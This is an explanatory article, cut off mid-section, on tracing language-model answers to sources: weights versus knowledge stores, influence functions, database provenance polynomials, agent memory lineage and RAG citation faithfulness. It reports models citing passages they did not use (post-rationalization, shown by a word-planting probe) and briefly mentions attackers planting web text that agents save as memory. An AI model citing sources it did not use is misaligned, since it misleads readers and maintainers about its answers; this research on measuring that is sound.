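# Tracing a language model's answers to their sources: lineage records in knowledge stores and influence functions in trained weights

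## What it means to trace an answer to its sources

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Tracing one of its answers means working back from the words to the data behind them. People may want to do this to check a fact, find out why a model got something wrong, or credit whoever wrote the source. How well it works depends on where the model got its information, as the question "What is the capital of Poland?" shows.

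Suppose two systems are asked for the capital of Poland and both answer "Warsaw". The first finds the record on Poland's capital in a collection of records and words its reply from that. The second has no records to consult. It was trained on an enormous amount of text, some of which mentioned Poland and Warsaw, and as a result it gives "Warsaw" a high probability as the next word. Only the first system has an entry that somebody could point to as the source of its answer.

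### A fact in the weights

The behaviour of a model without records depends entirely on numbers called weights. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, an illustrated introduction, compares them to the dials on a very large machine. Turning the dials changes the probability of each possible next word. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a piece of text. For example, the training program shows it "The capital of Poland is" from the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Nobody needs to label anything because the text already contains the right answer, as teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) explain. The training loss measures how bad the prediction was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability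 that the model gave to the correct word. If "Warsaw" got a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it got 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

The loss measures the size of the error but doesn't show which weights to change. The program works that out by computing the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the amount by which the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to more text. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?* describes this as a mechanical process in which billions of weights change in tiny steps.

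The documents get mixed together at this step. The program usually averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples, which is less erratic than using one example and faster than using them all, according to lecture slides from Charles University (2025). So the sentence about Warsaw may share a batch with a recipe and a football report, and the weights move once, by an average of the changes each would have caused alone. The next batch moves the same weights again. By the end of training, each weight is the sum of many small adjustments, and the separate adjustments can't be recovered from the final number.

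Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* that knowledge stored in a model's weights cannot be read, cited or moved to a different model. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) is more cautious and calls memory in the weights "often less transparent and harder to edit safely". The cautious wording seems fairer, because Gao and colleagues themselves cite research that extracts facts from models with fill-in-the-blank questions, and other research that locates facts in particular computations inside the network. But locating a fact in the network does not by itself show which document it came from.

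### A fact in a store

A store is a collection of separate records, each with its own address. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) describe a store in which each record consists of a subject, a predicate, an object and a note on provenance, or where the fact came from. The record for the example would be "Poland, capital, Warsaw". Its address is a hash, a fixed-length string that a standard formula computes from the subject and predicate, so "Poland" and "capital" always lead to the same address. For practical purposes, no other text has the same hash. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026), which uses the same kind of record, gives a fuller list of what the provenance note can hold, including the source, the time of entry, a confidence score and a pointer to the version.

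In Zahn and Chana's design, a small language model picks out the subject and predicate from the user's question. The program hashes them and fetches the record at that address, and a larger model uses the record and the question to write the answer. The program can log every step, and because each record has an address, a short line is enough to identify the question, the record and the reply. The chain from an answer back to the records behind it is called its lineage. Nobody can keep such a log for the model that learned about Warsaw in training, because every answer it gives draws on the same weights, which contain no separate entry for Poland.

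Many stores hold passages of ordinary text instead of such tidy facts, and the usual way to use them is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For every question, a search component called the retriever selected a fixed number of the best-matching passages (five or ten during training). The program joined each passage to the question, ran the model on each combined text and averaged the results, giving more weight to passages that matched better. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses a simpler version, in which an off-the-shelf search system finds Wikipedia text and the program attaches it to the question.

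In the example, the model's input would contain the question about Poland and a few sentences from an article on Warsaw. The weights don't change, and the model has the extra text only for that one answer. The system can record exactly which passages it supplied.

A RAG system still has its weights, though, so its answers can come from the weights as well as from retrieved passages. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues found that the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues. In other cases the answer presumably came from the weights, and a log of retrieved passages would list only sources that didn't contain it.

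### Support and cause

Tracing an answer to its sources can mean finding evidence for it or finding what caused it. Someone who doubts that Warsaw is the capital of Poland wants a source that says so. A developer whose model keeps giving a wrong capital wants to know what in the data made it do that. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that separate research communities had been working on these two problems under the single name "attribution". They call the search for evidence corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. A source supports a statement if a reader could conclude the statement from it, and a source contributed causally to an output if the output would have been different without it.

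Whether a source supports an answer does not depend on how the model works. Worledge and colleagues observe that if a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would support it. An atlas printed last week supports the answer "Warsaw" even if the model finished training a year ago and never had access to the atlas.

A source can also be unnecessary even when it is in the input. Lewis and colleagues had their system write quiz clues and tracked how much each retrieved passage mattered to each word. One clue named two Hemingway novels. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* mattered a good deal when the system produced the word "Sun", but after that the differences between passages faded. When the researchers gave the opening words of the title to a model without retrieval, it completed the title. So the passage supported the whole title but seems to have affected only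 its beginning.

Passages that influence an answer without supporting it are harder to spot, since nobody would think to look for them. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a model's training text for the passages that most favoured a given answer. One question asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, and the correct answer was Dutch. The top-ranked passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. It did not mention his language, but his birthplace makes Dutch a very good guess. The ranking is an estimate, which nobody confirmed by retraining the model without that passage.

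In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that linked the two names in each test fact, such as Warsaw and Poland in "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. The filtered model mostly did worse, but it got some facts right that the full model had got wrong. They attribute this to competition between answers. For example, sentences about Warsaw may have kept the full model from naming Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

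Support and cause also differ when a model misreads a passage. Suppose a RAG system is asked for the capital of Poland, retrieves a sentence saying that Kraków was once the capital, and answers "Kraków". The sentence doesn't support that answer, so a search for support would find nothing. A search for causes would find the misread sentence, and *ContextCite* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for causes. Most readers expect a footnote to cite a source that supports the statement and that the model used to produce it. Researchers call such a citation faithful.

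### Taking one document away

For a passage in the input, a causal test is cheap. Delete the passage, run the model again and compare the answers. For a training document the equivalent test is to train the model again without it. The resulting change is the leave-one-out effect, and it is the usual standard of causal contribution for training data. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, set it out in notation that most of the field shares. Let $z$ be one training example, $\hat\theta$ the weights after training on everything, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the weights after training on everything except $z$. Let $f$ be whatever one wants to explain, such as the loss on the answer "Warsaw". Then

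$$\text{leave-one-out effect of } z \;=\; f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

Say the full model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90, and the model trained without a certain travel guide gives it 0.88. Leaving out the guide raises the loss by about 0.02, so the guide helped a little.

Whether it contributed to the answer is less clear, because the retrained model would still say "Warsaw". Worledge and colleagues raise this problem and propose a stricter test, which counts a source only if the content of the answer changes without it. For example, suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A document contributed if removing it changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length. Most work on training data still measures the loss. This detects small shifts that don't change the wording, but it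 can also credit a document for an answer that would have been the same without it.

The larger difficulty is the amount of computation required. The training text that Chang and colleagues searched contains 365 million passages, and measuring the leave-one-out effect of every passage would take a new training run for each. Even a single comparison is noisy, because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Two runs on identical text therefore produce somewhat different models, and some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 may be due to chance. For that reason, *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains, attribution methods conventionally estimate what a newly trained model would do without the example, averaged over many possible runs. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removes this randomness, but the result then describes one particular run.

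In practice, researchers estimate a training example's effect on a model's output instead of measuring it, most often with influence functions. These are formulas for how the output would change if that example counted slightly more or less in training.

### The keyword-search baseline

Influence functions are expensive, and it is reasonable to ask whether they find anything that an ordinary search engine would miss. The usual comparison is with BM25, a keyword-search formula that long predates large language models. For a query $Q$ and a document $D$ it computes

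$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $q$ in the query. $\text{IDF}(q)$ is large for words that few documents contain, so "Poland" adds a lot to the score and "the" adds almost nothing. $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The fraction grows with that number but levels off, so a tenth "Poland" adds much less than the first. $|D|$ is the length of the document and $L$ is the average document length. Comparing the two keeps long documents from scoring higher just because they contain more words. The settings $k_1$ and $b$ control the leveling off and the length correction.

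BM25's formula doesn't refer to a model, so it would rank the documents in the same order for any model, including one that had never seen them. It also matches only words, so a page that describes Warsaw as Poland's seat of government scores nothing for "capital". It should therefore be decent at finding passages that support an answer, but not especially good at finding the ones that caused it. Chang and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared BM25 with their influence method. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that affect the model. A method that does worse than BM25 at finding statements of fact may therefore still be better at finding causes.

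### Exact tracing and approximate tracing

Some researchers who favour stores claim that a store allows exact tracing, while weights allow only approximations made after the fact. Whether either part of this claim is true depends on what one means by tracing.

A knowledge store's log can fairly be called "exact". If the system fetched the record for Poland, the log can show that, with the version and the time. The provenance note inside the record is only as good as what someone entered, and Gao and colleagues say their own record format is "not a guarantee". The log also omits what the model's weights added and lists passages that made no difference alongside those that did, so it doesn't show how much of the answer came from what the system read.

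A developer can log which documents were used to train a model's weights. *Traceprop* (2026) lists several tools that track the files and processing steps of a machine-learning project, and notes that none of them scores what any document contributed. Separate attribution tools produce those scores, but they have no connection to the records.

*MathaMAGICal* describes an algorithm, REPLAY, that avoids approximation by going backward through an actual training run and computing exactly how the output responds to a very small change in how much each example counts. This requires the training run as well as the finished weights, and the training has to be smooth in a mathematical sense, which depends on how the developer sets it up. Even then, the response to a very small change may not match the effect of removing a document entirely. In practice, a quantity that the algorithm carries from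 step to step also grew too large over a full run for the computer to represent.

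## A knowledge store that records where each item came from

Databases had exact lineage long before anyone built a knowledge store for a language model. A relational database keeps its records as rows in tables, and a query specifies exactly how to select and combine those rows. The program that runs the query can therefore also work out which rows each line of the answer came from.

### Why-provenance and where-provenance

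*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a line in an answer. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the line's inclusion, and where-provenance is the place in the source tables that its contents came from.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, show the difference between why-provenance and where-provenance with a small travel site. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The results include BayTours, which runs boat tours in Santa Cruz and Monterey. Its agency row and either one of those tour rows are enough to put it in the results. A set of rows that is enough to produce an answer is called a witness, and the why-provenance of BayTours consists of these two witnesses. The where-provenance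 of its phone number is a single cell in the agency table, even though the number would not appear in the results if BayTours had no boat tours.

Both kinds of provenance depend partly on how the programmer writes the query. The agency's name is in both tables, for example, so the query can copy it from either one and return the same answer with different where-provenance. A roundabout query can also add unnecessary witnesses to the why-provenance. The minimal witnesses, which contain no row that could be removed without losing the answer, stay the same however the programmer phrases the query.

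### One query worked by hand

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned this into algebra. Every source row gets a letter, and the database carries the letters along as it runs the query. Where it needs two rows together, it multiplies their letters. Where either of two rows would do, it adds them. A row that is absent counts as 0. The result is an ordinary polynomial. (A semiring is a set whose elements one can add and multiply by roughly the usual rules, but not necessarily subtract.)

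Take three records:

| Label | Record |
|---|---|
| x | Warsaw is the capital of Poland |
| y | Poland is a member of the European Union |
| z | Warsaw is the seat of Frontex, an EU agency |

The query asks for every city that is the capital of an EU member or the seat of an EU agency. The database first matches capitals with members. Records x and y both mention Poland, so they combine into one row, which gets the label x·y. The database keeps the city from that row and drops the rest. Then it goes through the agency seats and finds Warsaw again, with the label z. Finally it merges the two lists. Warsaw is on both, so the database keeps one row and adds the labels:

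$$\text{Warsaw}:\quad x\cdot y + z$$

Warsaw is in the answer because of x and y together, or because of z alone. If somebody deletes x, setting x to 0 gives 0·y + z, which is z, so Warsaw stays in the answer. If somebody deletes z too, the whole expression is 0 and Warsaw drops out. Neither check requires running the query again.

A plain list of the contributing records, {x, y, z}, would omit how the query combined them. Green and colleagues give an example with two answer rows that both depend on records r and s. The first row has the polynomial 2r² + rs, which means that the query can derive it in three ways, two of which use r twice while the other uses r and s once each. The second row has 2s² + rs, so its list of contributing records is the same. If r proves unreliable and has to be removed, the first row disappears, but the second stays because two of its derivations use only s.

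The same polynomial can also be used to calculate a confidence score for an answer. In a talk on *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, Tannen (2017) replaces the letters with confidence scores, multiplies the scores of records that the query uses together, and takes the highest score among alternatives. If x, y and z have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, then Warsaw gets 0.72, because 0.9 × 0.8 is more than 0.6. Tannen also remarks that tracking joint use alone is "basically like keeping a log". The plus signs show what would happen without a given record.

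The polynomial relates the answer to the records but doesn't show whether the records are true. Queries about absence are also harder. If someone asks for agency seats that are not capitals, deleting x would add Warsaw to the answer, which a polynomial with only plus and times can't express. In *ProvSQL*, Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) handle such queries with a form of subtraction in their extension to the PostgreSQL database. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, also from 2025, doesn't cover such queries.

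### Zahn and Chana's store

Zahn and Chana try to give language models something similar with fact records that have hashed addresses and provenance notes. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) adds rules for what enters such a store and what happens to old entries. Each entry, called a knowledge object, can be a single fact, a passage or a claim with its evidence. It has a source identifier, a timestamp, a verification status, information about consent, and links to earlier and later versions.

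A new object has to pass a write gate, which gives it a score:

$$S(K)=w_1\,s_{\text{rep}}(K)+w_2\,s_{\text{nov}}(K)+w_3\,s_{\text{src}}(K)$$

Here $s_{\text{rep}}$ is the source's reputation, $s_{\text{src}}$ is a reliability rating based on factors such as peer review and institutional backing, and $s_{\text{nov}}$ is novelty, which is high if nothing in the store has a similar meaning. The weights $w$ set how much each part counts, and in the experiments reputation counts most. All three parts can be scored without knowing whether the object is true. An object that scores above a threshold enters the active store, where the model can retrieve it. The rest go to an archive, and an administrator can promote them later.

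The archive also stores out-of-date objects. When Tim Cook succeeded Steve Jobs as head of Apple in 2011, a store that overwrites its records would have lost the record of Jobs. Zahn and Chana's store keeps both records and links them, so users can still look up who came before Cook. Keeping old records helps trace answers to their sources. Suppose a log from 2010 shows that an answer came from the record on Apple's chief executive. If the store had overwritten that record, anyone who followed the log today would find a different name from the one the model read.

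Zahn and Chana are among the researchers who claim that a knowledge store makes it possible to trace outputs to their sources, whereas tracing them through trained weights requires influence functions. They make the claim in a single sentence and don't test it. They also say that such a store could be used to pay contributors according to their "measured influence", which is harder than tracing sources. A log can show how often the system fetched a contributor's records, but a record fetched a thousand times may not have changed any answers.

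The experiments tested whether the gate improves answers. The main test used 50 objects. Ten were correct facts from reputable sources, and 40 were distractors, which were false or outdated statements worded to resemble the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions from the retrieved objects and also judged the answers. It got 13.3% right with all 50 objects in the store. With the gate on, the store held 12 to 14 objects, including all 10 correct ones, and the model got 100% right.

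The result is not very impressive, because Zahn and Chana had given the correct facts good sources and the distractors bad ones, and a gate that used only the source label also reached 100%. Their test on 73 facts from Wikipedia, with four distractors for each, is more informative. Accuracy was 98.1% with the gate, 96.4% with a gate that ignored the source label, and 85.2% with no gate.

Another of their tests put incorrect facts in verified sources. When 5% of those sources contained an incorrect fact, accuracy with the gate fell from 98% to 78%. When 30% did, accuracy fell to 30%. The lineage in these cases could still be flawless, because it would trace the wrong answer to the record containing the error and its reputable source.

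These figures measure the accuracy of answers, but two other tests come closer to measuring tracing. In one, Zahn and Chana stored three successive versions of 50 facts and asked for earlier values. The store with version links always found them, and a store that overwrote old values never did. This shows that the store with version links can retrieve earlier values, but not that the system can connect an answer to the records behind it.

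The other test simulated checking one fact along several routes, such as its version history and references in other documents. If each route has a confidence of 0.9, the combined confidence after three routes is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999. This formula assumes that the routes fail independently, so it would also give 0.999 to three documents that all copied the same press release. The score measures confidence that the fact is true. A test of tracing would have to compare the records listed in the log with the records that affected the answer.

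### Source notes on vectors

Inside a language model, text takes the form of vectors, long lists of numbers that encode meaning. In *Large Knowledge Models* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that these internal representations can't carry source citations, but that separate data objects can, even if they use the same kind of representation. He proposes saving such vectors as individual objects in a database, each with a note on its sources. Other programs could then add, correct or remove an object without retraining anything.

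Drexler prefers vectors to text because a model has to interpret a text again each time it reads it, and because putting a complex idea into words loses some of it. Whether or not he is right, his objects and Zahn and Chana's can be cited because they are stored separately. A program that knows which text a vector came from can label the vector, just as it can label a paragraph. A model's weights contain no separate object to label.

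Drexler's plan is a proposal, and he offers no experiment on tracing. It also makes lineage harder to record in one respect, because he wants AI systems to combine the stored sources, remove errors and draw new conclusions. If an object condenses forty papers, a note that lists them all doesn't show which part came from which paper.

### Memories made from other memories

AI agents already have this problem. An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools and often saving notes for later. Many of those notes are the agent's own summaries of documents, merged observations or inferences about what its user likes, rather than copies of a source. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of work on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that each time a system writes such a note, it should record the type of source, the time, the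 agent that wrote the note, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a confidence level and the history of updates. They also want the system to keep raw observations separate from extracted facts, inferences and revisions.

Suppose a travel assistant has recorded that a user ordered a vegetarian meal on a flight and later asked for vegetarian restaurants in Warsaw. From these two observations it infers a third memory, "The user is vegetarian." A lineage record links this memory to both observations and labels it as an inference, so that it isn't mistaken for something the user said. If the user then mentions that the restaurants were for a colleague, the assistant can follow the links to find the memory it should recheck.

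Wang and colleagues distinguish several kinds of link. "Derive" means the agent produced one text by transforming another. "Update" means a new version replaced an old one in the same place. "Invalidate" marks an entry as no longer usable but keeps it on record. A summary saved under a new name only derives from its source, while one that overwrites an earlier entry also updates that entry. None of these links guarantees that the summary is right. If the agent garbles a document, the result still derives from the document, even though the document doesn't support it.

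A database can store a total with the formula that produced it, but a language model's summary has no such formula. In an example from *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025), a query adds up the events in three records, which contain 10, 5 and 7. The database stores the total of 22 as a sum in which each amount keeps the label of its record. If someone deletes the record with 5 events, the total becomes 17, and it is clear why. If a language model had written a summary of three reports and one were removed, the links would identify the summary as affected, but the model would have to write it again from the other two.

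The links also become less informative when summaries are made from other summaries. Suppose an agent summarizes 50 messages a day and then combines seven daily summaries into a weekly one. The weekly summary is correctly linked to all 350 messages, but that is little help to someone who wants to check one sentence. To narrow the list, the agent would have to record the sources of each statement as it writes the summary, and the model may get those sources wrong.

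Existing systems fall well short of this. Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems themselves, without a second independent rater. All seven at least partly supported recording writes and retrievals, but none fully handled conflicting memories or checked memories against evidence. The gap also matters for security, because an attacker can plant text on a web page that an agent reads and saves. Once the agent has paraphrased the text, the link to the page may be the only remaining sign that the memory came from an untrusted source.

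### What it costs to keep lineage

Researchers have measured the overhead of tracking provenance in databases. Sen and colleagues found that queries took about two to three times as long overall with their extension as without provenance. Tannen reports an overhead of about 30% for ORCHESTRA, an earlier data-sharing system. *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024) reports the lowest overhead, for a system called PredTrace. It saves some intermediate results while a query runs and works out the contributing rows only if someone asks for them. On a 1 GB database, this added an average of 34.7 milliseconds to queries that averaged more than five minutes, and 4.5 MB of storage. Part of the difference is probably because PredTrace finds the rows behind an answer, whereas Sen and colleagues' system records how they combine.

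Comparable measurements for language-model stores are scarce. Zahn and Chana point out that small objects need more metadata for the same amount of content. A note on source, time, consent and version may well be longer than the fact it describes. Large objects need less, but a whole document can mix reliable and unreliable statements under one label. Checking novelty also gets slower as the store grows, because the gate compares each new object with everything already there. Zahn and Chana say the archive needs only modest storage, but in their main test it would have held about 37 of the 50 objects, nearly three times as many as the active store.

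Wang and colleagues note that detailed records can also expose private data, since they may contain a user's documents, passwords and old memories. If a person withdraws consent, Zahn and Chana's store has to delete the record from both the active store and the archive. Summaries that used the record may still repeat its contents, so the program needs lineage to find them too. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that the systems they reviewed protect their records against later changes. That is fine for a developer looking for a bug, but an auditor would have to take the operator's word that nobody had edited the log.

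### When a language model is one of the steps

Even a complete log that nobody has tampered with doesn't show which of the records supplied to a language model contributed to its answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish "use", which means only that the program supplied a record to a step, from causal contribution, which they call "depend-on", and from support. An ordinary log captures only use. Establishing causal contribution requires a rerun or some other way of tracking how information flowed, and establishing support requires a reader's judgment. For example, a model can be given ten passages and depend on only one of them. More detailed logging doesn't help, so Wang and colleagues advise developers to spend their money on the ability to replay a run instead.

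Zahn and Chana observe that a model may receive the correct fact along with several false ones, called distractors, and still give a wrong answer. The log would then list all of these facts as inputs but not show which one the answer was based on. The model may name a source itself, but experiments are needed to test whether the source it names is the one it used.

The same would happen if a program gave a language model the three records about Warsaw and asked whether Warsaw is the capital of an EU member or the seat of an EU agency. The model would answer yes and the log would list x, y and z, but the model might have combined x and y, relied on z, or ignored all three and answered from its weights. The database could write x·y + z because the query specified how the records combine. Nobody has such a specification for the language model, so the only way to set x to 0 is to remove that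 record and run the model again.

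## Retrieved passages: does the cited source produce the sentence?

A RAG system usually cites its sources by printing, after a sentence, a bracketed number that refers to one of the retrieved passages. This is more specific than a log of everything retrieved. But the model produces the number the same way it produces words, by predicting what comes next, and nothing forces it to cite the passage it used.

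Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Most earlier evaluations checked only whether the document supported the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. It has retrieved one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may instead have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then cited the first document because it matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and describe the citation as right for the wrong reason. Post-rationalization can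 also produce a wrong citation, if the model cites the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin". A careful reader would catch that error, but couldn't tell a faithful citation from a correct but post-rationalized one, because the two look identical.

Whether the model used the cited document or answered from its weights matters more to the people who maintain the documents than to a reader who only wants evidence. Correcting an error in the document should correct the answer if the model used it, but the error may well remain if the model answered from its weights.

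Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, since the search plays no part in producing the answer. Systems that write the citations along with the answer are more likely to be faithful, and most of the experiments below concern these.

### What audits of deployed systems measure

Chat assistants in everyday use retrieve most of the sources they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that from less than 1% to 5% of the web addresses they cited came from the model's memory, depending on the platform, and the rest came from search results.

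Citations that don't support the answer are a bigger problem. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated the answers in May and June 2025. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. One Gemini answer credited a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

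The journalists judged whether the source supported the claims, so the study measures support, not causation. Because the 31% also includes answers that gave no sources, it isn't quite a rate of bad citations.

Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, reached very different figures. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. These included 4.1% that the pages contradicted or conflicted with and 7.0% that the retrievable text didn't address.

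Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. The questions probably account for part of the gap between the two audits, since the health questions averaged 44 words and often described complicated situations. The software that judged support agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it disagreed. The researchers adjusted the 56.7% estimate to try to correct for these errors.

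Agnoli and colleagues also found that an overview's accuracy, graded against criteria written by doctors, was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. That could happen if much of the content came from the model's weights, but this kind of audit can't show whether it did. All three audits compare finished answers with the pages they cite, because outsiders can't rerun a commercial search engine with a page removed.

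### The planting probe

Researchers who run a model themselves can change the text it receives. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation shows where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, with five passages for each.

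First the model answers a question with citations. The researchers pick a statement from the answer that has a citation, typically just a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and add those words to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it. Then the model answers the question again with the altered passage, and the researchers check whether it now cites that passage for the statement. Adding "Emperor penguin" to an unrelated passage does not make the passage evidence of anything, so a model that then cites it is presumably matching words.

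The result depended heavily on where the researchers planted the words. The model cited the altered text in 12% of cases when they used a random document, in 57% when they used a passage that the model had judged relevant but never cited, and in 55% when they used a passage that it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude the 30 to 37% of cases in which the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer.

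Wallat and colleagues found that planted words attracted a citation 57% of the time in the setting where planting worked best. They conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. That share could be higher or lower.

### Repeating the probe with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon. The researchers added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but now cited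 passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the input.

They also added a control that the original study lacked. A raw rate counts every citation of the altered passage, including any that the model would have made anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a run on the same passages without the planted words:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cited}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cited}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

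For a passage that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero, so the whole raw rate counts. Taking the four words out restores the original input exactly, and because the researchers had the model always choose the most probable next word, it repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite that passage. For a passage swapped in from a different question, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%.

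It is a different matter if the model had already cited the passage for another sentence. That citation will be there in the control run whether or not anyone plants anything. If the researchers count a citation of the passage anywhere in the answer, the control rate is therefore 100%, and the high raw rates mean nothing:

| Questions | Planted in an uncited passage: attributable rate | Planted in an already cited passage: raw rate | Same passage, no planting | Difference |
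|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 points |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 points |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 points |

The planted words made the model somewhat less likely to cite those passages at all, though without the control, 79 to 90% would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, they found an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues describe counting in this stricter way, so the control doesn't by itself refute their 55%.

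The control also doesn't explain why the rates for uncited passages are so far below 57%, since there was nothing to subtract. Part of the gap arises because the 57% figure leaves out answers that didn't repeat the statement, while Khan and Bhuyan kept them. Including those answers would still leave a rate of at least about 36%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different models, instructions and planted words. The rate also depends on the kind of text. RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web pages instead of Wikipedia, had by far the lowest rate with the same model and instructions, so a rate from one set of questions is weak evidence about a model in general.

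Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had made from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding correct final answers. This training did not detectably improve citations. On Natural Questions, the three agents followed the planted words in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model, but the study may have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9%, about twice the original model's.

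This isn't surprising, because an agent gets the same reward whichever passage it cites. One weakness of the comparison is that the agents had learned to run their own searches but here had to work with five fixed passages. They might cite differently when they choose what to read. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words, which should at least teach it to resist this particular trick.

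### What a moved citation proves

In the Heath Ledger case, four words were enough to move a citation, but this does not show that the first citation was unfaithful. The model may have taken the answer from passage 1 and cited it for that reason, then cited passage 4 on the second run because the wording there was closer to its own sentence. Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful, but they measured only that roughly one in seven can be moved. A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful. The model may have answered from its weights and cited the supporting passage only because its wording was the best match.

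Even the second citation is open to interpretation. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, passage 4 did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following instructions, and they didn't check by hand how often this explains the citation. The planted words might also have changed how the model arrived at its answer. Wallat and colleagues note that ruling this out would require looking inside the model.

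The probe is still good evidence that the citation can depend on wording alone, so the citation is a poor guide to where the answer came from. To test whether the Ledger article produced the answer, one would have to rerun the model without the article.

### Looking inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated how a model decides to cite. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, twice on each question, once with a document containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with a randomly chosen factual sentence of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it.

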